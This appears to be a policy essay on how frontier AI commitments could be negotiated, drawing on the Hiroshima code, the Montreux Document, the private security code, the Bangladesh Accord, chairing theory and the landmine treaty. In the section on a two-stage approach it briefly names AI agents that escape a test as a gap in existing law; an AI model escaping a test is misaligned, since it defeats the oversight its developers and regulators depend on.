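Some governments did want companies to sign. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called on developers to "sign and implement" the code as soon as possible, and the Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) said the first signatories would follow "in the near future". Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that governments were still trying to persuade companies to sign and had not released a list of signatories.

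Fourteen months later, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still not explicitly endorsed or signed the Hiroshima code. That is slightly overstated, because one of them, Inflection AI, publicly supported the code when it came out. Its blog post, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised the code for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States, though a blog post is a much weaker commitment than signing a list that a government keeps.

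The G7 has not explained why it addressed companies in general and collected no signatures. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), which the Japanese government funded, offers two possible reasons: the 11 actions were too vague for developers to subscribe to, and the G7 has no permanent staff to continue the work alone.

The way governments asked probably mattered more than the vagueness of the text, which cannot be the whole explanation because fifteen companies had already accepted the equally vague White House text by September 2023. The White House had approached companies by name, whereas the G7 leaders called on "organizations developing advanced AI systems" to commit to the code, so no particular company had to say yes or no.

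The Hiroshima code had more success with governments. Officials told CSIS that the G7's work had helped shape Biden's executive order, Japan's guidance and the EU's AI Act. Members of the European Parliament hoped that a more detailed version of the code could count as proof of compliance with the EU's rules. CSIS recommended adding that detail during 2024, with extensive help from companies. Instead, the EU appointed its thirteen experts and the G7 turned to an OECD reporting scheme. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) reports that the scheme received 25 company reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026.

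In the Hiroshima process, states controlled the agenda and the negotiation, but implementation was up to the companies. This complicates Natorski's view that states remain in charge.

### Private security: first the states

Governments have had more success with private security companies, which also work across borders. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies hired them to guard diplomats, convoys and bases. Some of the guards killed civilians, most notoriously in September 2007, when employees of the American firm Blackwater shot and killed 17 Iraqis in Nisour Square in Baghdad. It was often unclear which country should investigate or prosecute, and people spoke of a legal vacuum.

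Switzerland had started work on the problem before then. In December 2005 its government told the foreign ministry (FDFA) to launch an international initiative, according to the FDFA's *Private military and security companies*. Switzerland's partner was the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a recognised role under the Geneva Conventions in protecting victims of war. Representatives of 18 countries attended the meetings, according to the swissinfo journalist Julia Slater. Campaign groups and the security industry also took part, but only states adopted the text, 17 of them by consensus at Montreux in September 2008.

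The Montreux Document covers three kinds of state. A contracting state hires a security company, a territorial state has the company working on its soil, and a home state is where the company is registered or based. In Iraq, for example, the United States was both a contracting state and Blackwater's home state. The document's first part sets out what international law already requires of each kind of state, and the second lists good practices, such as licensing and supervising companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive* counts 27 obligations and 73 good practices.

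According to FDFA's *The Montreux Document*, the text answers legal questions "without creating new obligations", and ICRC's *The Montreux document* (2009) adds that it is not legally binding as such. The drafters also took no position on whether the industry was legitimate, so governments that disliked private armies could accept the document, as could governments that employed thousands of guards. The first 17 governments to accept it included Afghanistan, Iraq, China, the UK and the United States. By the FDFA's current count, 61 states and three international organisations support it.

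The legal summary meant that a security company could no longer plausibly argue, nor its government plausibly accept, that no law applied.

### Then the companies

The Montreux Document described what states should do about private security guards, but it contained no promises for companies to sign. After two industry associations had voiced support for it, companies worked with governments and civil society groups on a separate text, and Switzerland again acted as convener. In November 2010, 58 companies signed that text, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, in Geneva.

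The code has rules that a manager can put into a training manual, covering when guards may use force and how a company vets and trains its staff, manages weapons and handles complaints. More than 700 companies had signed it by September 2013.

At that point signing was a light commitment, because nobody was checking compliance. The participants had agreed to create an oversight body, and the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) opened that month as a non-profit association under Swiss law. *The Articles of Association* make ICoCA responsible for promoting, governing and overseeing the code, and divide its members into companies, governments and civil society organisations. About 135 companies joined at the start, along with six governments and 13 civil society organisations. Roughly four out of five signatories had not joined. Some were probably tiny or had gone out of business,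 but the drop suggests how many signatories a code can lose when oversight and membership fees are introduced.

The three groups each hold four of the 12 seats on the board, ICoCA's executive decision-making body. The board seeks consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs some support from every group, so companies and governments cannot combine to overrule civil society. British and Swiss officials hold government seats.

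The association relies mainly on certification and field monitoring. To be certified, a company has an outside auditor check it against a recognised management standard, then gives the association further information about human rights. The company pays the auditor, as with the White House Accord, but here a body that the companies do not control decides which standards count and whether the evidence is good enough.

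It is hard to tell whether guards now harm fewer people. No register records shootings by each security company's guards, as one did for the chemical releases that King and Lenox studied, so researchers cannot easily compare members with non-members. The wars that made the industry notorious also wound down in the same years. There is better evidence that the code gave buyers and campaigners an agreed description of proper conduct, and that more than a hundred companies accepted outside scrutiny that the industry had lacked.

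### Dividing the duties, and buying from members

Keeping state duties and company duties in separate documents made both easier to write. At Montreux, the states could settle what the law required without needing companies to accept it. They also didn't have to agree on how a guard at a checkpoint should respond to an approaching car. The legal question was settled by the time the companies wrote their code, so they could promise to train guards properly without conceding that a treaty between states bound them directly. Campaigners could spend their time on the details of the promises.

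It also helped that the governments had already written down their own responsibilities by 2010, because a company might reasonably have resisted making promises about matters that governments were neglecting.

Government customers gave security companies much of their reason to pay to join the association. The Pentagon, on instructions from Congress, sponsored a management standard for these companies and wrote it into contracts. The State Department required companies bidding to protect its diplomats to be members of the association. Under UN guidelines, UN agencies were to hire armed guards only from companies that had signed the code, and a Swiss law that took effect in 2015 required companies offering security services abroad from Switzerland to sign it.

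A company that depended on such contracts would lose its best customers by staying out, while one that guarded shopping centres for private clients had much less to lose. The code was therefore voluntary in law but close to compulsory in the part of the market where guards had attracted the most criticism.

### The space code that failed

The EU tried something similar for outer space but failed. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The EU's member states drafted a voluntary code of conduct among themselves and published it in December 2008. Countries that joined would avoid deliberately damaging satellites, limit debris, and tell each other about risky manoeuvres.

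EU officials discussed the draft with the main space powers one at a time and issued a revised version in 2010. The United States announced in January 2012 that it would work on an international code but would not simply adopt the EU's. The EU did not present the project to a large group of countries until that June, in Vienna. It held open consultations in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg over the next two years and changed the text in response. By then many governments saw the code as a European product that they were being invited to approve.

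In July 2015 the EU brought more than 100 countries to UN headquarters in New York for what it had planned as the final negotiation of a code. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa jointly insisted that any such talks take place within the UN and under a clear mandate, and other countries in Latin America and Africa had similar objections. Although the meeting was held at UN headquarters, the General Assembly had not asked anyone to negotiate a code there. The week became another round of consultations instead of a line-by-line negotiation of the text, and the project stalled.

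The missing mandate was a convenient objection for some countries. Russia and China were promoting their own treaty against weapons in space and had little reason to support a rival text. Some governments also feared that the draft would make fighting in space look legitimate, because it allowed a country to destroy a satellite in self-defence.

Countries with no competing treaty raised the objection too, so it was more than an excuse. They were concerned about who gets to write rules for everybody. In 2019 the UN's committee on outer space, which includes Russia and China, adopted 21 guidelines on the safe and sustainable use of space by consensus. The guidelines cover some of the same ground as the EU's programme, including debris and sharing information about objects in orbit, but not the military questions. Countries accepted at least part of that programme when they had written it together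 in a forum they recognised.

### Why Montreux worked and New York didn't

The Montreux Document also lacked a UN mandate, and China still joined it. The lack of a mandate therefore cannot be enough to make a text fail, and the explanation must be something the EU did differently.

One difference is that Montreux restated duties states already had, while the space code called for new restraint in the use of satellites that matter to a country's defence. Governments will examine a drafter's right to make demands more closely when the demands are greater.

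The conveners also had different interests. Switzerland had little stake in guarding convoys in Iraq, and the ICRC's involvement made it easier to present the exercise as a clarification of humanitarian law. The EU's members operate satellites, and the code they had chosen the terms of would have bound them as it did everyone else.

Timing is the difference a convener can most easily control. The governments that first adopted the Montreux Document worked on it over four meetings, and others could join once the text was finished. The EU had a complete draft of its space code three and a half years before it opened the project to a large group. It then needed the agreement of countries it had not consulted while the structure was still open. Because a space code is worth much less without Russia and China, the EU could not start, as Switzerland did, with the 17 most willing governments.

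The Hiroshima code was drafted within the G7 and all the governments there took part, so the EU's problem did not arise. Companies, rather than governments, were invited late.

### Two stages for frontier AI

The Hiroshima process also skipped Switzerland's first stage. Nearly all of the code is about what companies should do. It contains little more for states than a promise to develop monitoring tools and a reminder to respect human rights law.

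A Montreux document for AI would fill that gap. It could distinguish the state where a developer has its headquarters, the states where it trains and runs its models, and the states that buy them, and list the obligations each already has. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. Governments could spell out what that means for a company whose model might give a novice useful instructions for making them. Developers, governments and civil society groups would then write a separate code for companies, perhaps starting from the Hiroshima text.

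The first stage would be harder than it was at Montreux, because there is less law to restate. The Geneva Conventions and human rights treaties extensively covered armed men shooting civilians, but no existing treaty specifically covers training runs, stolen model weights or AI agents that escape a test. The drafters would soon be proposing new duties on those subjects, as the EU did with its space code, and China and the United States would both have to be willing to do so.

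The small number of frontier developers both helps and hurts the company code. They could all meet together, and each could explain in detail what a clause would involve. But while one missing security company hardly matters among 700 signatories, if one of the half-dozen strongest AI developers stays out, the others have to compete with a rival that has accepted no limits. And if a board like ICoCA's gave its four company seats to signatories of the White House Accord, two thirds of the companies under supervision would sit on the body that supervises them.

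AI companies also differ more than the word "developer" suggests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the 2023 promises about protecting model weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. They recommend writing commitments for a particular company or layer of the supply chain. This would be much easier in a code drafted with the companies than in one drafted by ministers for "organizations" in general.

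The biggest obstacle to repeating the private security code's approach with frontier AI is that governments are not the main customers. They could make the security code matter because they bought so much of the service. Frontier developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so losing a government contract would hurt them but seldom put them out of business. Large corporate buyers and insurers could ask for certification, although they have less reason than a government to worry about harm to people who are not their clients. The closest substitute for government buying power is control over access to a market. The EU has that control through the AI Act, but using it means passing a law, which the private security code did not require in most countries.

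The G7 governments could still test their influence as customers by agreeing to buy frontier models only from developers that have endorsed the Hiroshima code by name and reported on how they apply it. A developer with many other customers might refuse, but refusing a particular buyer is harder than ignoring an appeal to the whole industry.

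## Chairing, and the use of a neutral chair

The expert chairs of the EU code held two jobs, writing the text and running the meetings, so their case cannot show what chairing adds by itself. A convener's main work is over once the parties have arrived, and a drafter can't make a meeting discuss a clause. The chair decides which clause comes up first, who speaks, when to break off for private talks, and when the parties have agreed. (The section on decision rules covers how the chair of the 1997 landmine conference used these powers.)

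Between meetings, a chair also learns what the parties won't say in front of each other. Suppose three developers and a coalition of campaign groups are negotiating how long outside evaluators should have with a model before its release. Privately, the developers would accept up to 30, 45 and 60 days respectively, and the coalition would accept as few as 14. In public, every developer insists on a limit of ten days and the coalition demands 90, so a deal looks impossible. A chair who has met each party alone knows that all four would accept anything from 14 to 30 days.

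### Why parties accept a chair

The standard account of chairing is by Jonas Tallberg, a political scientist at Stockholm University, and is best known from his 2010 article *The Power of the Chair*. He set out the theory earlier in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), where he asks why governments that guard their authority let somebody else control the procedure. He answers that negotiations without a chair tend to break down in three ways, each corresponding to a job that the parties hand over to the chair.

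*Agenda management* deals with talks that have too many subjects or keep returning to the same ones. Voting can make this worse. For example, three developers might be willing to make only one promise between them. The first prefers testing, then security, then reporting. The second prefers security, then reporting, then testing, and the third prefers reporting, then testing, then security. Testing beats security by two votes to one, security beats reporting, and reporting beats testing, so the group could keep voting without ever settling on one. A chair can prevent this by fixing the order of the votes, but the order also determines the winner. If the group first chooses between testing and security, reporting wins the final vote, but if it starts with security and reporting, testing wins.

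*Brokerage* addresses the problem of hidden limits, as in the example of the evaluators. A party that reveals its true limit early may get nothing in return, so all parties exaggerate their limits and may miss a deal they would all have accepted. *Representation* means speaking for the group to outsiders, as someone would need to do if developers wanted to discuss a draft law with a government.

These jobs give the chair two sources of power. One is knowledge of each side's limits, the subject (often from a secretariat) and the rules. The other is control of procedure, from the timetable of the whole negotiation to the summary at the end of a session.

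### How chairs tilt results

A chair can use the same powers to serve their own interests. In the evaluator talks, a chair from one of the developers could propose 14 days, while a chair from the coalition could propose 30. Everyone would accept either figure, and the losing side might never find out that the other side would have agreed to the figure it preferred.

The decision rule affects how much influence a chair has. Tallberg expects consensus to restrain chairs and majority voting to free them, and the example supports this. If any three of the four parties could adopt a text, the chair could get agreement on anything from no access at all, which the three developers would accept, to 45 days, which the coalition and two developers would accept. *Leadership in the European Convention* (2007) describes a real case, in which the chairman of the body that drafted a constitution for the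 EU had considerable influence through the agenda. He lost that influence as the talks turned into bargaining that required unanimity.

Tallberg's main evidence comes from the EU, where governments took turns chairing meetings for six months at a time. In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, he reconstructed six negotiations from 1999 to 2002 and asked whether each would have ended the same way with a different country in the chair. He found that chairs made agreement more likely and also steered it in their own favour. In one case, Germany held the chair in the first half of 1999 and, after lobbying by its carmakers, delayed a directive on recycling old cars. In another, also covered in his *The Power of the Presidency*, France chaired the 2000 talks on how many votes each country should have and ended up with as many as Germany, which had over 20 million more people.

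Tallberg chose cases in which the chair had strong and unusual preferences. This made the chair's influence easier to see, but it also made the test harder, since a chair with extreme views should struggle to get its way. The cases cannot show how often chairs tilt results when they care less. Many EU scholars had thought the chair had little power, partly because other governments expect it to be neutral. Tallberg sets out a rival theory based on this expectation, in which chairs act impartially because it is the proper thing to do. The expectation surely restrains some chairs, although it did not stop Germany from protecting its carmakers.

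Chairs may be powerful even in small groups. *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2019) reports two experiments on voting committees in which a chair who could break ties had more control over outcomes than rational-choice theory predicts.

In frontier AI talks, the information a chair gains may matter more than control over procedure. An executive who chaired talks among developers would learn how much delay or expense each rival could bear, which is commercially valuable. A government official would have less use for that information, but officials have preferences too. Jay Clayton, who chairs the US task force on the White House Accord, serves a president who opposes slowing down.

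### One draft on the table

A chair's strongest tool is the *single negotiating text*. One person or team holds the draft, and everyone else criticises it without submitting their own. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and describes how President Jimmy Carter used it in the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. Carter's team went through about 23 drafts in 13 days. The *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a practical guide, advises the parties to say how and why the current draft is unacceptable to them.

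The method suits talks with many sides because it avoids the need to reconcile rival drafts. If eight developers each brought their own text, there would be 28 pairs of drafts to reconcile, whereas a chair working from one text needs to collect only eight sets of objections. The method also makes concessions easier. A company that proposes a compromise shows its rivals that its position can change, but it can accept the chair's compromise while still complaining about it.

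The biggest trial of the method began in 1975 at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, where delegates were trying to write one treaty on everything from fishing to deep-sea mining. After six weeks of deadlock, they asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write a text, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. The chairmen circulated it on the last day of the session as a basis for further talks, without committing anyone.

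The quality of each part of the circulated text depended on the material available to its chairman. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, report that the committee on coastal waters could draw on compromises already worked out by informal groups, including legal experts from about 40 countries. On seabed mining, the chairman of the working group first wrote a draft that largely reflected the developing countries' position, then consulted privately and produced a more balanced one, which missed the deadline. The circulated text therefore leaned towards the developing countries and let a new international authority decide whether states and companies could mine at all. Stevenson had led the American delegation and Oxman had served on it, so they were hardly neutral, although they blame the timetable more than the chairman.

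In 1977 the conference president and the committee chairmen combined the parts into one document. Under the arrangement described in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10*, the president could make suggestions, but each chairman made the final decision on his own subject. The text was "purely" a "procedural device", not a formal proposal that would stand unless enough countries voted against it, so any delegation could still suggest changes. In practice, though, a clause already in the text had an advantage over one that someone still had to argue for. When the conference adopted the treaty in 1982, the United States voted against it, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining. Those rules had been revised for years by then, so the US vote can't be attributed entirely to one early draft.

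A chair can reduce the risk of bias by circulating a compilation, which shows the parties' competing proposals side by side in brackets. Parties accept a compilation more readily than a chair's own text, but it leaves the hard choices to them. At the plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, replaced a disputed draft with his own streamlined compromise. Delegates had about an hour to study it before the next plenary. PINA, a Pacific news organisation, reports that the compromise omitted the article on plastic production and that most countries rejected it as a basis for talks.

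Mark Zuckerberg's draft of the White House Accord worked much like a single negotiating text, since the other executives reacted to one document. But the draft was held by a future signatory rather than a neutral chair.

### Trust in the chair

Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, point out that a chair's formal powers are modest. In UN climate talks, the rules allow chairs to open and close sessions, limit speaking time and rule on points of order. To hold private meetings or write compromise texts, chairs need the consent of the parties, who give or withhold it depending on whether they think the chair is competent, fair and well disposed towards them.

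Walker and Biedenkopf compared the climate summits in Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015, using documents and 31 interviews. Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, chaired the Copenhagen talks with no experience of such negotiations, and called for a vote in a process that worked by consensus. His office had also secretly consulted a small group of countries. When the Danes tried to offer compromises, other delegations refused them. The French chairs in Paris had a large team of experienced diplomats and had spent over a year building relationships. Delegations let them hold closed meetings and write the final text, then adopted it.

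The United States and China had also moved closer together, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and countries could now set their own targets. Trust in the chair was probably necessary for the Paris Agreement, but we can't tell from two summits how much it contributed. Denmark was a small country with a good environmental reputation, which is what people usually look for in a neutral chair, but it still lost the delegates' trust through its own conduct.

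### The Bangladesh Accord: an international organisation in the chair

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,000 people, most of them garment workers. Within about three weeks, clothing brands and trade unions had agreed on the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* describes it as a legally binding five-year agreement. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, it started with 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and had 220 brands by July 2015. It covered more than 1,600 factories with over two million workers.

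The speed was partly due to the unions, which had been promoting a similar agreement since before the disaster, though only two companies had signed it. ETI (2013), an alliance of companies, unions and charities that works on labour rights, says that the global unions led the development of the Accord, with contributions from brands and campaign groups. The neutral chair's job was to run the steering committee that governed the Accord afterwards, not to produce the text.

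Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on that committee, up to three each, and the ILO, the UN's labour agency, chose the chair. The ILO was a natural choice because it already seats employers and workers beside governments and knows about factory safety. Tallberg's theory predicts that an official from such an organisation will favour its ideals over any one member's interests. Those ideals include safe workplaces, but the brands had just promised those in writing.

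When two sides have equal seats, a dispute between them can end in a tie. If the chair broke every tie, one side would soon stop regarding the ILO as neutral. The Accord therefore allowed either side to take a dispute to binding arbitration, and courts could enforce the result.

The unions used this clause in 2016, when they brought two cases against global brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards on time or helped to make the repairs affordable. The brands objected to the cases going ahead, but the arbitrators allowed them in September 2017. Both brands then settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names remained confidential, and the arbitrators never ruled on whether either had broken the Accord. The clause still differs from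 a voluntary pledge, because the unions could use it to obtain payment from a signatory.

A rival scheme helps to show how much the chair contributed. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to join the Accord, largely because of the legal liability, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also had an independent chair, the former US congresswoman Ellen Tauscher, but it did not include unions as equal partners with the right to take a member to arbitration. An independent chair could make the Alliance's meetings fairer but couldn't give workers rights that its members had not granted.

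The Accord was less neutral towards factory owners, who had no seats but had to carry out the repairs. Many resented a committee of foreign brands and unions that could cut them off from their customers. In 2020, a Bangladeshi body that gives owners an equal share of the seats took over the inspections. The brands and unions still agreed a new pact in August 2021 and later extended the programme to Pakistan, according to the International Accord.

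### The Santiago Principles: a fund owner and the IMF

By 2007 government-owned investment funds, many of them in the Gulf and Asia, were buying large stakes in Western companies. Politicians in the United States and Europe worried that these governments might use the investments for political ends, and some proposed restrictions. The funds therefore had a strong reason to agree on their own rules before anyone imposed worse ones.

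In spring 2008, 23 countries with sovereign wealth funds formed a working group with two chairs to write rules for the funds. Hamad Al Suwaidi was a senior finance official from Abu Dhabi, whose funds the rules would cover. Jaime Caruana came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which also supplied the secretariat. The IMF had expertise in public finances, and its members included both the investing and the receiving countries. But Western countries hold a large share of its votes, so a lone IMF chair might have looked like their representative. Having both chairs could reassure fund owners that the rules were not being written against them, and Western governments that the owners were not writing them alone.

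The group agreed on 24 voluntary principles in Santiago that September, after about five months. They cover a fund's legal basis, its governance, and how it invests and manages risk. Under one of them, a fund should prepare an annual report and financial statements to a recognised accounting standard, but doesn't have to publish them. The audits under the White House Accord have a similar gap.

Sven Behrendt assessed the funds' compliance for the Carnegie Endowment in 2010 and judged that implementation was far from complete. Funds from democracies generally did better than those from authoritarian states. Edwin Truman of the Peterson Institute, who had scored funds on transparency since before the principles existed, found that the average score improved while some large funds still disclosed little. Norway's fund was already very open in 2008, so its good marks are weak evidence of what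 the principles achieved. The financial crisis also made Western governments much more eager for foreign money, which removed the threat that had led the funds to negotiate.

Joint chairs therefore helped to produce a text quickly and to get nearly all the important funds to accept it. The funds then reported on themselves, and the chairs could not make a reluctant fund disclose more.

### ISO 26000: a rich and a developing country

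In 2005, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, began work on a guide to social responsibility. It paired a developing country with a rich one throughout the leadership, an arrangement it calls twinning. Jorge Cajazeira of Brazil chaired the working group with a Swedish vice-chair, and the two countries' standards bodies shared the secretariat.

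Experts came from six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category for researchers, consultants and others. A national delegation could include one expert from each. By the end, about 450 experts from 99 countries had taken part, and they had met eight times on five continents.

Twinning addressed a suspicion that rich countries would use social standards to keep out poorer countries' exports. A Brazilian chair could credibly tell developing countries that this was not the plan, or tell a European delegation that a clause seemed designed to do it. Tallberg notes that joint chairs have another advantage because each has a reason to watch the other.

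The standard was published in November 2010 after more than five years of work, and runs to over 100 pages. It contains advice but no requirements, and its text includes a statement that it isn't suitable for certification. Industry had opposed creating another certificate that customers might demand, and some developing countries had the same concern. National bodies approved the standard by a large majority, although the United States and India voted against it.

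So many groups took part in ISO 26000 that the easiest way to deal with a disputed demand was to turn it into guidance. Twinned chairs can make such a process fairer, but not fast. ISO 26000 took five years, which is longer than frontier AI commitments have existed so far. A smaller group would lose some of the breadth that made the standard credible.

### Who could chair talks with frontier developers

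The ILO and the IMF both knew their subject and already had the main sides as members or participants. No organisation is in that position for frontier AI.

| Possible chair | Trust | Expertise | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | High in many developing countries; the US government opposes central oversight | Has a scientific panel, but little inside knowledge of unreleased models | Broad for states, none to bargain with companies |
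| OECD | Good among rich democracies; China is not a member | Runs the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code | Collects companies' reports under that scheme |
| ISO | American and Chinese bodies both take part; campaigners may think industry too strong | Good on management standards, thinner on catastrophic risk | Can publish a standard but not oblige anyone to adopt it |
| Switzerland | No leading frontier developer of its own; good record as a host | Strong on negotiation, limited on testing models | Host of the 2027 summit |
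| Singapore | Works with both the United States and China | Its AI Safety Institute leads joint tests | None beyond its own invitation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members trust it; others would see a trade body | Best access to developers' staff | Only what its members give it |

A chair need not represent any of these. The League of Nations appointed an independent president, Arthur Henderson, for its disarmament conference. Oxman (1979), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of The Sea*, cites that precedent when discussing Shirley Amerasinghe, who stayed on as president of the law of the sea conference after leaving Sri Lanka's delegation. The conference had to vote to keep him, and the Latin American countries were opposed. A respected scientist could chair talks on AI in the same way, but would have to get staff and authority from someone else.

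Two co-chairs look more promising than any single candidate. A Swiss diplomat and a technical expert from Singapore could cover each other's weaknesses, and neither would gain much from learning a developer's limits. Companies would probably accept them more easily than an official from Washington or Brussels. But the pair could not threaten to legislate if the talks failed, and the Santiago case suggests that much of a chair's influence comes from that threat.

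Choosing the parties may be harder than choosing the chair. In Bangladesh, the ILO was the neutral chair between brands and unions, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration. Talks among AI developers alone would include no party comparable to the unions. A dangerous model would harm the general public, and no organisation can claim to represent the public as a union represents its members.

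Antitrust law would also complicate a chair's efforts to broker a deal. A chair who is told in confidence how much testing each company would accept can find a deal without the companies telling one another. But American courts can treat competitors who coordinate through a middleman as conspirators, so a neutral chair would not make it legally safe for companies to discuss a pause or a limit on releases. Outside testing is a better subject to start with. Before the Geneva summit, the Swiss government could ask each developer, in confidence, for the longest period of outside testing it would accept, and then circulate one draft.

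## Decision rules, and treaties made without the holdouts

A chair decides when to declare agreement, but the decision rule sets how much agreement is needed. The rule therefore affects how strong a text is and who joins it.

Under *consensus*, any party can block a text, but a party can dislike the text and still let it pass. A UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A *qualified majority* is a set share of the votes, commonly two thirds at treaty conferences. Under *open signature*, each party accepts or declines a finished text, as at Seoul.

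A vote at a treaty conference settles only the treaty's wording. Each government then decides whether to ratify, so a state that loses the vote can still stay out of the treaty.

### Thirty states and two objectors

Suppose 30 states are negotiating a treaty on frontier AI. One clause would require developers to let an independent laboratory test each model for weapons risks before release. Twenty-eight states support the clause. The other two object, and nine of the world's ten frontier developers are headquartered there.

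Under consensus, the two objectors can block the clause indefinitely. The other 28 will probably settle for a sentence saying that states should encourage independent testing where appropriate. All 30 can accept that sentence, so it covers all ten developers but requires nothing of them.

Under a two-thirds rule, the clause needs 20 votes and has 28. The objectors would have to win over nine more states to stop it. If they fail, they can refuse to ratify, and the treaty then binds 28 states that host one frontier developer between them.

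Under open signature, nobody can vote the clause out, but the drafter has less reason to adjust it for doubtful governments. If six of the 28 supporters would have gone along with a conference majority but don't want to sign a text that somebody else has finished, 22 signatories are left.

| Rule | The clause | States that join | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Softened to encouragement | 30 | Ten, by a clause that requires nothing |
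| Two-thirds vote | Unchanged | 28 | One |
| Open signature | Unchanged | 22 | One at most |

None of the rules gets a strong clause applied to the nine developers that matter most. Outvoted objectors still have some influence, because the majority wants their developers covered. They can offer to join in return for an exception, and the majority must then decide whether their membership is worth it. The negotiators of the landmine treaty faced that choice with the United States in 1997.

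### Deadlock under consensus

In the mid-1990s, governments discussed landmines in two forums that worked by consensus, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's members finished revising its landmine rules in May 1996. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban on antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them, but the revised rules still allowed armies to use the mines within technical limits.

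The CCW still works this way. In November 2026 its members met to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark complains that states had agreed just to talk for a fourteenth year.

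A consensus rule also lets one state stop a meeting before it reaches its subject. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda for talks on autonomous weapons, and the talks lost two of their five days. Human Rights Watch argues that the rule favours powerful states, because a small country that blocks a text risks alienating allies it depends on.

The argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers involved. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the new mandate lets experts recommend a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief said this path was still open. If the talks produce a protocol, the countries building the weapons will have accepted its wording, but after more than a decade those countries have agreed only to keep working.

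### Canada's deadline and Austria's drafts

As the CCW conference closed in 1996, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of states that favoured a ban on anti-personnel mines. Stuart Maslen and Peter Herby, who attended the final negotiations for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), count 50 full participants and 24 observers at the meeting in Ottawa that October (*An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, 1998). Full participants had to endorse a declaration calling for the ban.

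On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not warned the governments in the room. The ICRC's president, the UN secretary-general and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, supported him at once, which made the invitation harder to ignore.

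Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, using language that many delegates already knew from the CCW and the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons. A core group that included Canada, Austria, Norway, Germany, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa steered the process. Different members hosted the meetings, and Austria revised the draft throughout.

The most important revision was to the definition. The CCW rules covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the ICRC feared that an army could claim some other primary purpose for almost any mine. Austria's first draft kept "primarily", but Austria removed it after 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997 and the ICRC and the campaign argued against the word.

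Supporters of a ban disagreed over compliance checks. Germany wanted something like the inspections in arms control treaties, while Mexico argued that a humanitarian treaty didn't need them. The compromise required each state to report annually and allowed a majority of members to authorise fact-finding missions.

In June, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, where 97 signed a declaration that sent Austria's third draft to a final negotiation in Oslo. The organisers let any state sign, and the signatories would decide the text in Oslo by vote. Other states could attend only as observers, alongside the ICRC and the ICBL.

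### The American amendments

The Oslo conference opened on September 1, 1997, and elected Jakob Selebi, a South African ambassador, as its president. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 participating states and 32 observers. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments. An amendment needed a two-thirds majority if delegates could not reach consensus on it.

This rule protected Austria's draft. If all 90 states voted, an amendment would need 60 votes, so 31 states could defeat it. African countries made up about a third of the participants, and some were among the most heavily mined in the world. They insisted on an immediate ban with no exceptions.

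The United States had decided only in August to take part. It first asked for permission to keep using mines in Korea, and for a definition that would allow three anti-tank systems containing antipersonnel mines. The treaty was going to permit anti-tampering devices attached to an anti-tank mine. American negotiators wanted to add devices "near" the mine. One negotiator told Velin this was like painting the word "dog" on a cow. The change would have permitted the antipersonnel mines scattered around the anti-tank mine.

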